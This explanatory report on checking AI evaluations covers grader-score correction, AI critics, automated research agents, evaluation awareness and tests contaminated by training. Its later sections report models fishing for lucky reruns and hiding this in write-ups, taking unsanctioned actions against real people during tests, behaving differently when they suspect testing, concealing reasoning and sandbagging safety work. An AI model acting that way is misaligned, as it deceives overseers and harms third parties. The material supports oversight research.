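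In practice the gain is often smaller. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Dorner and colleagues found that the ceiling exceeded two only when leading models of the time graded Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. Using the grader's probability for each answer, instead of a yes-or-no grade, raised the ceiling, but the ceiling was still below two when Llama-3.1-405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5.

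A grader can do better if checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the grader makes only a fraction ε of the graded model's mistakes, the limit rises to 2/ε, so a grader that makes a tenth as many mistakes could in principle make each label worth 20. The actual ceiling can be much lower. The shop's grader makes about half as many mistakes as the model it grades, which would allow a factor of nearly four, but its ceiling is 1.6.

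### Close agreement and a wrong verdict

Companies often measure how well a grader agrees with people, then use its raw scores if agreement is high. Arawjo, who wrote the statistics package evalstats, gives an example where this leads to the wrong decision. A student builds an AI that gives feedback on practice job interviews, then adds style rules to make the feedback plainer. A grader scores the old and new versions out of 25 on 60 interviews. The new version scores 0.08 points lower, with a range from 1.15 lower to 0.98 higher, so the rules seem to have made no difference.

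The student then labels 15 random outputs of each version without knowing which is which. The agreement between these labels and the grader's scores is 0.83, where 1 is perfect. After correction with PPI, however, the new version is 1.43 points better, with a range of 0.53 to 2.32. The grader's scores hid this improvement because they favoured long feedback, and the new rules made feedback shorter.

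Arawjo simulated these scores, with a true gain of 1.5 points and a length bias chosen to almost cancel it. The example therefore demonstrates the mechanism but not how common it is. The correction changed the verdict in about 63% of 60 repeated draws, so it would often have missed the gain with so few labels.

A second example uses 860 real essays on four topics by students learning English. Six AI graders scored them, and the average of their scores had "substantial agreement" with human raters (a weighted kappa of 0.66). The raw AI scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the scores that trained raters gave to every essay did not (p = 0.47). Correcting the AI scores with 30 human labels per topic removed the false finding (p = 0.31). Across 300 random draws of those labels, the corrected test showed a significant difference 5% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

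A grader that reliably tells good work from bad can have high agreement even if it gives one group slightly lower scores. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, uncorrected scores produced the most false findings when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a consistent grader adds little random noise, so even a small bias becomes statistically significant.

The shop's grader agrees with people on 171 of 200 replies, or 85.5%. With the same agreement, its score would have been 14.5 points too high if all 29 mistakes had been wrong passes, and 14.5 points too low if all had been wrong fails. The shop should therefore apply the correction however high the agreement is.

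*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) uses human labels to correct the grader's confidence within groups, such as pairs in which one answer is longer. It reports that this made graders' choices more accurate. A company that uses this method would still need a separate random sample to measure the remaining errors.

### When the correction fails

**The grader influenced which outputs people labelled.** Suppose the shop labels 200 replies that the grader passed and none that it failed. About 86% of them are good, so PPI subtracts 14 points from the grader's overall pass rate of 80% and gives 66%, which is too low. The other correction gives no estimate, because measured specificity and J are both zero. The shop can detect the problem by comparing the grader's pass rate in the sample with its pass rate overall. In a random sample of 200, the two should usually be within 5.5 points of each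 other, but here they are 100% and 80%. This check would not detect that someone had picked replies on which the grader was confident, if the usual share of those replies were passes. A validator should therefore ask for the record of the random draw, including any replies that reviewers skipped.

**People saw the grader's marks before labelling.** Suppose seeing the marks leads them to accept half of the 22 bad replies that the grader passed. They now label 156 replies good, and PPI gives 78% instead of 72.5%. The margin also shrinks from 5.2 points to 4.2, so the result looks both better and more precise. To detect this, the shop can have other people label some of the same replies without seeing the marks. If these blind labels match the grader's marks clearly less often than the original labels do, the original labels are not independent of the grader.

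**Something changed after the labelling.** A company that updates its model may be able to keep using its old labels, depending on what changed. The table shows two possibilities for the shop.

| Change since the labelling | True rate | Grader's pass rate | Sensitivity-specificity correction with old labels | PPI with old labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 80% | 73% | 73% |
| More replies are bad | 50% | 67.5% | 50% | 60% |
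| Bad replies are more convincing, so specificity falls to 40% | 73% | 85% | 83% | 78% |

Lee and colleagues prefer the sensitivity-specificity correction because it stays accurate in the second row, where the grader's error rates have not changed. But an update to either the AI being graded or the grader can easily change those rates, and then this correction can do worse than PPI.

Using labels from one model to correct another model's score carries the same risk. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but when Mistral Large graded them, Gemma appeared 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both scores with the same sensitivity and specificity put Gemma even further behind, by 33 points, with a range of 19 to 49.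 The grader's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, with a range of 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true difference of 4.8.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between them and its range. A range that excludes zero is a strong warning against sharing labels, but sharing can still be unsafe when the range includes zero. On mathematics questions, the range included zero, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind even though the models were almost tied.

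After any update, the shop should label a fresh random sample and compare the grader's error rates with the old ones. Small samples reveal only large changes; with 55 bad replies in each, specificity would have to change by about 18 percentage points to stand out from chance.

**The human labels are wrong.** Both corrections estimate how the labellers would have judged all 10,000 replies. If the labellers mislabel one in ten good replies as bad and one in ten bad replies as good, PPI gives about 68%, even if their mistakes are unrelated to the grader's. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that PPI and a similar method were on average more accurate than a small set of expert labels alone, but it treated expert labels as the truth.

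To find labelling errors, the shop can have a second expert blindly relabel a random part of the sample, not just the replies where the first expert and the grader disagree. If the two experts often disagree, the shop needs clearer rules for what counts as a good reply, or better-informed reviewers. If they agree, they may still share a mistake, for example because both wrongly believe the shop accepts laptop returns for 30 days.

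## Checking AI work that is too hard for people to judge unaided

Human labels can correct an AI grader only if the people who write them can tell good work from bad. The shop's staff can do this for customer emails. But someone reviewing a research paper or several thousand lines of unfamiliar code may miss serious errors even when reading carefully. Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided. In the simplest method, an AI critic reads an output and points out possible flaws, which a person then confirms or rejects.

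If people notice many errors only when a critic points them out, the number they record depends on the critic. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, 200 of which contain one serious bug each, and reviewers always recognise a real bug once the critic points it out.

| Help for reviewers | Bugs found | Recorded share of buggy programs | Bugs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 6% | 140 |
| Weak critic | 90 | 9% | 110 |
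| Strong critic | 150 | 15% | 50 |

The true share is 20% in every row. A weaker critic makes the model's record look better, and the company can't tell from its own files how many bugs the critic missed. A copy of the model may well be a weak critic of the model's programs, since their errors are correlated.

### AI critics

In an early test of AI critics, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise short summaries of stories and articles (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). One critique was that a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom when the setting was a video game. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone.

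Nobody knew how many flaws there were in total, so this figure does not show how many remained. The researchers therefore also had people write deliberately misleading summaries, with a record of the flaw in each. Assisted reviewers found these known flaws 50% more often.

What assisted reviewers reported depended heavily on what the model had pointed out. They reported about 150 flaws for every 100 that unaided people found, and roughly 100 of those 150 came directly from the model. This doesn't prove that assisted reviewers searched less, because they might have found some of those 100 by themselves.

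Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could detect flawed answers with how well they could explain the flaws. The models were worse at explaining, and there was no clear sign that this gap narrowed in larger models, which suggests that the models had relevant knowledge they didn't convey to reviewers. A validator can send an expert any output that a critic rates as probably flawed but cannot convincingly explain why.

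*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI critic, CriticGPT, on code. Paid programmers inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than programmers from the same pool, who spent a median of 50 minutes on each program.

The researchers planted bugs partly because people who compare critiques may not notice an important problem that the critiques leave out. A known bug gives raters something to look for. Raters also agreed more about which critique was better when they had a description of the bug.

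A second test set contained natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself. People preferred model critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with natural bugs, compared with more than 80% for inserted ones. Neither set is representative. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder to spot, and models might not make such mistakes on their own. The natural set included only bugs that a human rater had already caught, so it left out any that people overlook.

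Using planted errors to estimate how many natural ones reviewers missed requires an assumption about how easy the natural ones are to find. Suppose a company plants 100 bugs, and assisted reviewers find 80 of them along with 40 natural bugs. If reviewers find natural bugs at the same 80% rate, there are about 40 / 0.8 = 50 natural bugs, and reviewers missed 10. If they find natural bugs at half that rate, there are about 100, and they missed 60.

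AI critics also report bugs that don't exist. Longer critiques caught more real problems but included more invented ones. When programmers edited CriticGPT's output, together they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms. The programmers often kept or deleted its comments and less often added their own, so such editing does little about problems the critic never mentioned.

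Every program in both test sets had a known bug, so the results don't show how often the critic flags correct code. If a critic flags 80% of buggy programs but also 30% of correct ones, and one program in ten is buggy, then 1,000 programs produce 80 correct warnings and 270 false ones.

CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people working unaided had rated "flawless". The data may still contain errors that both the people and CriticGPT missed.

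### Tests with a known answer

To measure what assisted reviewers miss, a validator needs tasks whose answers someone else knows. One design is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried in 2022. Non-experts do a task with AI help, and experts who can do it unaided score the result. It is called sandwiching because the AI's ability lies between those of the two groups.

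Suppose an AI alone answers 150 of 200 questions correctly. Non-experts who consult it correct 20 of its 50 wrong answers, but also replace 10 of its right answers with wrong ones. They finish with 160 right, or 80%. The validator should report the 20 and the 10 as well, because people who accepted every AI answer would still have scored 75%. Experts should score the answers blind, though any mistake they share will still be counted as correct.

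In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge who does not know which is right. Each AI can expose flaws in the other's argument. Researchers test debate on questions with hidden answers and count how often the judge picks correctly. According to McAleese and colleagues, the early experiments mainly used multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories the judges had not read. A single passage in such a story can often settle the dispute, which is rarely true of a research question.

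The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses these tests in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), an essay on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. He doubts that a large team of ordinary crowdworkers could evaluate new work in string theory, even with AIs debating it for them.

He also suggests using finished research that the AI has not seen. For instance, physicists who don't know string theory could try to reproduce a recent result with help from an AI whose training data excluded it. In fields without agreed answers, such as philosophy, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in arguments and see whether AI helps people find them.

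### Research that the original authors graded

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 in model usage for each question, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would.

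The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help. But they gave up their most ambitious ideas after small tests and drew sweeping conclusions from the failures. One agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals to detect a change in its data, and when these failed, it argued that no such signal could work.

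The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and had their own preferred approach to each question. With scores this low, bias probably didn't decide the outcome, but a closer result would require blind grading. Two papers are also a small sample. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same failures, though newer models may do better.

Acceptance through ordinary blind peer review is weak evidence that an AI-written paper is good. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can also submit many papers and mention only the acceptances. If each of 20 poor papers has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one is accepted is 88%. A validator should therefore ask how many papers the developer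 submitted.

In the study, the agents also sent their drafts to their own AI reviewer and to outside reviewing tools. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the problems the human experts later raised. But it listed the most damaging problems alongside minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

These results do not show that the AI reviewer can recognise good work. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. A proper test requires papers that experts would accept. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that this tool "cannot be trusted in isolation".

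AI reviewers may do better when they can run the code behind a piece of work instead of only reading the write-up. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which agents published studies with code and data and reviewed one another's work. Maier considers the agents reliable checkers when they ran the code.

### A hidden research result

The research group Epoch AI used a finished paper describing a successful training method as a hidden answer. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way of training a model. Neither model had seen the hidden paper or had internet access.

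Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after the researchers adjusted for this and excluded gains from outside the task's scope. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models suggested otherwise in their write-ups. They had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both models also presented methods based on existing work as new.

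Suppose a method has no effect, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will then be about 1.5 points above average. A validator can remove this advantage by rerunning the submitted method a fixed number of times and counting every result. She also needs the full log of experiments, because a write-up can describe the best run accurately and omit the other nine.

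In contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that their agents hid or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. Secondary agents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was told to double-check them, caught every case. The two studies used different tasks, and in Epoch's study, reruns could raise the score.

A hidden answer can also leak into a model's training data. While Epoch was finishing its study, newer models came out that had probably been trained on the paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the paper's method without disclosing this. It still did not match the original, but its score no longer measured whether it could invent something new.

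### Automated alignment researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a more favourable result. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models. The agents proposed 1,601 methods. For each behaviour, the best method closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model's benchmark score and a perfect score. In all ten cases, the best method also improved the score on a separate benchmark that the agents never saw.

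The agents' best method beat the best human method on the seven behaviours for which human researchers proposed ideas. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could try about 150 methods for each behaviour, so the paper does not treat this as a direct comparison.

The researchers built in many checks, several of which relied on AI:

| Check | Who or what carried it out |
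|---|---|
| Whether the training code uses forbidden data | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Whether the code matches the agent's description of it | An AI monitor |
| Whether behaviour improves on benchmarks | Fixed rules for some benchmarks, AI judges for others |
| Whether the model keeps its general abilities | Fixed rules |
| Whether the agent can read the hidden benchmark | File permissions that block access |
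| Whether the model behaves well in new conversations | Claude Sonnet 4.6, as both auditor and judge |
| Whether the agent cheated | Claude Sonnet 5 screened the logs, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed suspicious ones |
| Whether the benchmarks are sound | People, who read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each |

Claude Opus 4.8 thus proposed the methods, approved their code and confirmed suspected cheating. The file permissions are stronger evidence because they don't depend on any model's judgement. The test of general abilities didn't rely on a model's judgement either, but it was not very sensitive. All ten winning methods scored lower on following instructions, by up to 12 points, but they still passed because the test could detect only larger drops.

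The AI monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, as the models in Epoch's study did. The 2.4% excludes any cheating the monitor missed. If people read a random 100 of the other 1,562 logs and found no cheating, they could conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 47 of the 1,562 contained cheating. Chen, Wen and Kirchner note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

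In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on an AI-run audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was working directly to raise the audit score, so the audit was a less independent test than in the main experiments, where nobody used it to select methods.

### Errors that survive review

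*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that even honest agents could produce a large body of convincing but wrong research. The paper is about research meant to show that the next AI system is safe. Much of this research involves tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a more capable one.

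Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the rest. If reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors in an AI's papers and 10% of the subtle ones, training removes most of the obvious errors and leaves most of the subtle ones.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Errors caught | Recorded error rate | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 50 | 95 | 9.5% | 15% |
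| After training | 10 | 50 | 14 | 1.4% | 6% |

The papers have improved, but less than the record suggests. Reviewers caught 63% of the errors before training but only 23% afterward. If the company uses the old 63% to correct the new record, it will estimate an error rate of 2.2%, about a third of the true rate. So it has to measure its reviewers' catch rate again after each round of training, using the kinds of errors that remain.

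Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why AI errors may be harder to catch than human ones. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to look for it. Agents can also produce more papers than people have time to read properly.

Correct papers can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that a new AI system is safe, but all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten could fail together, so they are not independent evidence. Reading only the most important papers would make the problem easier to manage, but if an agent selects them, the conclusion depends on its selection.

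In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research cannot rely on this, because a mistake may be discovered only after a company has released a dangerous system. They do not measure how often such mistakes occur. Experiments by Wen and colleagues support part of their argument, finding that training models for human approval made wrong answers harder for people to recognise.

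### The comparison with ordinary science

Carlsmith is more optimistic about research that experiments can test. He distinguishes work judged by a single number, such as a benchmark score, from what he calls normal science, in which researchers ask whether an experiment was sound and what the explanation predicts next. People have a good record of evaluating normal science, and he thinks it includes much alignment research. AI researchers can also repeat experiments faster than biologists and have full access to the systems they study.

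He expects more trouble with conceptual research, such as philosophy and long-range forecasting, where people have no experiment or proof to rely on and must judge the arguments by thinking about them. He accepts that a case for an AI's safety is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an estimate of risk. But he hopes AI can automate empirical research first, and that this will produce better ways to evaluate conceptual research.

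The disagreement is largely about how far the empirical part can be separated from the judgement it requires. Bowkis and colleagues reply in effect that even routine experiments require researchers to choose which behaviour to look for and how to interpret it. Carlsmith's standard is also lower in one respect, since he wants AI research to be as good as that of top human experts, who make mistakes too.

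The studies by Kirgis and Epoch give Carlsmith some support. Experts could recognise poor research, and researchers who examined the experiments could identify inflated claims. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Epoch needed to do both, because the models' reasoning revealed why they had repeated their runs. But these studies can count only the errors that people found, so they provide little evidence about the subtle errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

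### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Scalable oversight is meant to supervise work that nobody can check, but every test with a known answer uses checkable work. Success on these tests therefore has to carry over to the harder work.

Suppose non-experts with AI help catch 90% of errors in solutions to problems that take an expert an hour, 80% for problems that take a day, and 65% for problems that take a week. They will probably catch fewer than 65% for problems no expert can solve, but these results do not show how many fewer. Their catch rate could drop suddenly if harder problems lead to a new kind of error.

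Carlsmith proposes training an AI on easy problems, testing it on harder ones that researchers can still check, and using the results to predict how it will do on problems they cannot check. Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can tell whether the prediction is right without evaluating the AI's answers to the hardest problems. That requires either a reliable theory of how AI abilities carry over or a method of oversight that already works on those problems.

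A validator can still reduce the extrapolation from test problems to real work by choosing problems that resemble that work in subject, length and type of error, and by reporting results separately for each level of difficulty. She can also have reviewers record verdicts on work that can't yet be checked, then score those verdicts if the answer becomes known, as it does for many forecasts. The answer may come too late to inform a decision about releasing a dangerous system.

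## When the AI recognises the test or helps to run it

Tests with known answers show how a model will perform in real work only if it behaves the same way in both settings. A model may recognise that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. It may then give the answers its evaluators want but act differently with ordinary users, so good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

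When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and recorded low rates of misbehaviour. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo concluded that because Astra showed so much evaluation awareness, these rates "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

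Mythos 5.2 may wonder whether it is being tested without being able to recognise a test, since it might wonder just as often during real work. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI researchers examined samples of real use and confirmed written reasoning about grading or monitoring in about 0.01% of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. These rates can't be compared directly with the 96%, because the samples came from other models and the counts include only what the models wrote down.

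### How awareness distorts a result

Let a be the share of test runs in which the model thinks it is in a test, and b the share of real cases in which it thinks so by mistake. Let t be its rate of misbehaviour when it thinks it is in a test, and u its rate when it does not. Then

rate in the test = a × t + (1 − a) × u

rate in use = b × t + (1 − b) × u

and the test understates misbehaviour by

(a − b) × (u − t)

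Suppose a model recognises 960 of 1,000 test runs and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves in 2 of the other 40. Its misbehaviour rate in the test is 0.2%. If it mistakes a tenth of its real work for a test and misbehaves in 5% of the rest, its rate in use is 4.5%. An evaluator could count only the 40 unrecognised runs, which gives a rate of 5%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 0.6% to 17%. Those 40 runs may also involve unusual tasks, and the model may have recognised some of them without writing it down.

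The error disappears if the model can't tell tests from real work (a = b), or if it behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested (u = t), so awareness alone does not show that behaviour would differ. The OpenAI researchers found that during one stage of training o3, an earlier OpenAI model, the share of alignment tests in which it remarked on being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though this stage included no alignment training. Previous experiments had shown that such remarks affected how often the finished o3 misbehaved. But the researchers also found that in a scenario where the model could lie to a safety board about its survey answers, it reasoned more and more about oversight while continuing to misbehave at a high rate.

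When a model often recognises tests, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. Suppose a sound model passes a safety test 99% of the time, and an unsound one passes 96% of the time because it usually recognises the test. A pass multiplies the odds that a model is sound by only about 1.03, while a failure multiplies the odds that it is unsound by 4.

### When the model thinks nobody is real

A test can also overstate how badly a model would behave in real use, because a model that suspects it is in a simulation may do things it would not do to real people. Transformer describes an AISI simulation in which Astra wrote malicious code and created fake identities to deceive software developers. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so AISI cautioned that the model might not act this way in the real world.

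A case from July 2026 makes it harder to excuse a model's harmful actions on the grounds that it thought it was in a test. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with real internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). In simulated replications that Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues studied for AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026), Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

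They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. What a model writes about its situation may not determine its behaviour, which also limits what an evaluator can do with the formula above.

### Estimating the difference

Building tests from real work can make them harder for an AI to recognise. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks are realistic, but the result depends on how well the company can detect misbehaviour, and OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. If each model misbehaved 100 times, and monitoring caught 80 of Sol's cases and 40 of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags despite misbehaving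 equally often. People could estimate how much of the drop is real by reading a random sample of the unflagged runs.

Retrospective searches look through records of what models have already done. In 2026 Anthropic searched for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of these. Claude reviewed them and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

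The search found all four known incidents, but a search that catches as few as 47% of incidents could plausibly do the same. Earlier scans had already found these four, so they may be easier to spot than any that remain. Most of the records came from tests and training, so the search provides little evidence about everyday use, but a company could search records of everyday use in the same way.

Researchers can measure the effect of evaluation awareness more directly by changing how aware the model is. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic has looked inside a Claude Mythos model for unspoken signs of this awareness and studied what happens when researchers suppress them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 of 500 ordinary runs and in 15 of 500 runs with the signs suppressed. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about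 1.7 points. A third group of runs, with an unrelated internal change of the same size, would show whether any such interference increases misbehaviour.

Measuring how often a model is aware of being tested does not replace such an experiment. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, internal evidence connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

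The missing estimate matters for a current dispute about why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in tests based on the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement. The test scores alone are consistent with both explanations.

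### A model that debugged its own tests

A model can also affect its results by helping to run the test. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's safety testing, Anthropic disclosed that staff under time pressure had used the model to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluations. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the systems that measure its abilities, but did not think this posed a significant risk, because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. It promised to monitor the practice.

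That reasoning is partly circular, since some of the evidence about the model's goals may have come from tests it had helped to repair. The repairs could also distort the results without any bad intent. Suppose a model misbehaves in 50 of 1,000 test cases, and 30 cases crash the scoring program, including 20 of those 50. If the model repairs the program by making it skip cases that crash, the recorded rate of misbehaviour will be 3.1% (30 in 970) instead of 5%.

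Evaluators can catch this by keeping a set of old transcripts with human verdicts and scoring them before and after every repair. They should also compare the number of cases that went in with the number that came out, and have a person rather than the model approve changes to the scoring code.

Anthropic has since given Claude other roles in its safety checks. Besides the review of 9.2 million transcripts, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". These roles don't show whether Claude still debugs its own tests, so a validator has to ask. Anthropic has also become less confident about alignment in general. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raises the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents in cybersecurity tests. This weakens the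 kind of reassurance Anthropic gave about Opus 4.6.

### Choosing versions until one passes

Developers test many versions of a model during training and use the results to decide what to change. If a company repeats this until a version passes, any version it releases will have passed. Passing therefore no longer distinguishes a training process that produces sound models from one that only removes the failures the tests can find.

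Suppose a model misbehaves in 200 of 1,000 kinds of situation. The company tests it in 100 of the 1,000, and it fails in 20. The company then trains the model until it passes in all 100.

| Effect of the training on the other 900 situations | Failures on the original tests | Failures on a new test | Failures across all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes nothing | 0% | 20% | 18% |
| Fixes half the failures | 0% | 10% | 9% |
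| Fixes all the failures | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The company's own tests give the same result in every row, and only the new test tells the rows apart.

In 2025, a critic of Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 asked whether the document would have looked noticeably different if the model had been deceptive. Members of the team replied that they had not trained hard against their alignment tests, and had relied heavily on improvised tests that kept changing. They had also tested early versions of the model, and argued that a deceptive one would probably have slipped up at some point in its development. But one of them conceded that much the same problem arises if a company keeps training until its best testers can no longer find bad behaviour.

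Astra's results raise the same question. Transformer reports that Astra scored 0.0% on an OpenAI test that tempted models to cheat on hard problems. The test recreated the conditions behind an earlier incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who helped investigate the incident, said the sudden drop to about zero looked like "whack-a-mole", as if OpenAI were covering up specific problems and leaving their cause in place. Astra did misbehave in AISI's simulation, which gives his view some support, though the simulation tested a different kind of task.

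The remedy is a test set that nobody uses to train the model or choose between versions. The automated alignment researchers described earlier faced a hidden benchmark of this kind. The test set should contain different kinds of situations, because what the model learned about old cases may also apply to new ones built from the same template.

A hidden test set easily loses its value through reuse. If a version fails and the company fixes it, the test has begun to guide the training. Even without fixes, testing enough versions will eventually produce a pass by luck. A validator should ask how many versions took the hidden test and what the company did after each failure. Hiding the test also doesn't protect against a model that can recognise tests in general.

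### When training uses the evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators read it for signs of misconduct. This evidence can lose its value if training rewards or punishes what the model writes in its reasoning. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 300 of 1,000 tasks and mentions the shortcut in its reasoning in 200 of them. If developers then penalise those mentions in training, the model might still take shortcuts in 300 tasks but mention them in only 50.

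Anyone who counted only the admitted shortcuts would record a 75% fall, even though the model takes as many shortcuts as before. A validator should therefore check whether any part of training scored the model's written reasoning.

The OpenAI researchers faced a related ambiguity in a test where o3 could falsify a log. Between a late stage of its capabilities training and its release, reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write down its thoughts about the test. They warn that training against written reasoning, or against probes of a model's internal activity, may only make the model better at avoiding detection.

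A company can therefore use a signal to train a model or to check it, but should not expect the same signal to work well for both. To test whether written reasoning is still informative, the company can look for shortcuts without relying on the reasoning, such as by inspecting the finished work, and then measure the share of them disclosed in the reasoning. If that share falls from one version of the model to the next, a drop in disclosed shortcuts is no longer good evidence of better behaviour.

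### The same task under two descriptions

Both the monitors and the people who read the work can miss some misconduct. For example, when a model deliberately does a poor job, the result may look like a genuine failure on a hard task. According to Transformer, OpenAI acknowledged in Astra's system card that if the model tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

Transformer also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he is "very worried" that Astra is doing this on safety tasks it doesn't like. An evaluator can test for this by giving a model the same coding tasks described either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. For example, the model might complete 20% of the graded items under the first description and 30% under the second.

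A score of 20% would not look suspicious by itself if the tasks were hard. Comparing scores under the two descriptions can reveal deliberate failure without anyone having to judge individual failures, because honest failures should be about equally common under both. Only the description should change, because otherwise a lower score on the safety tasks might just mean they were harder.

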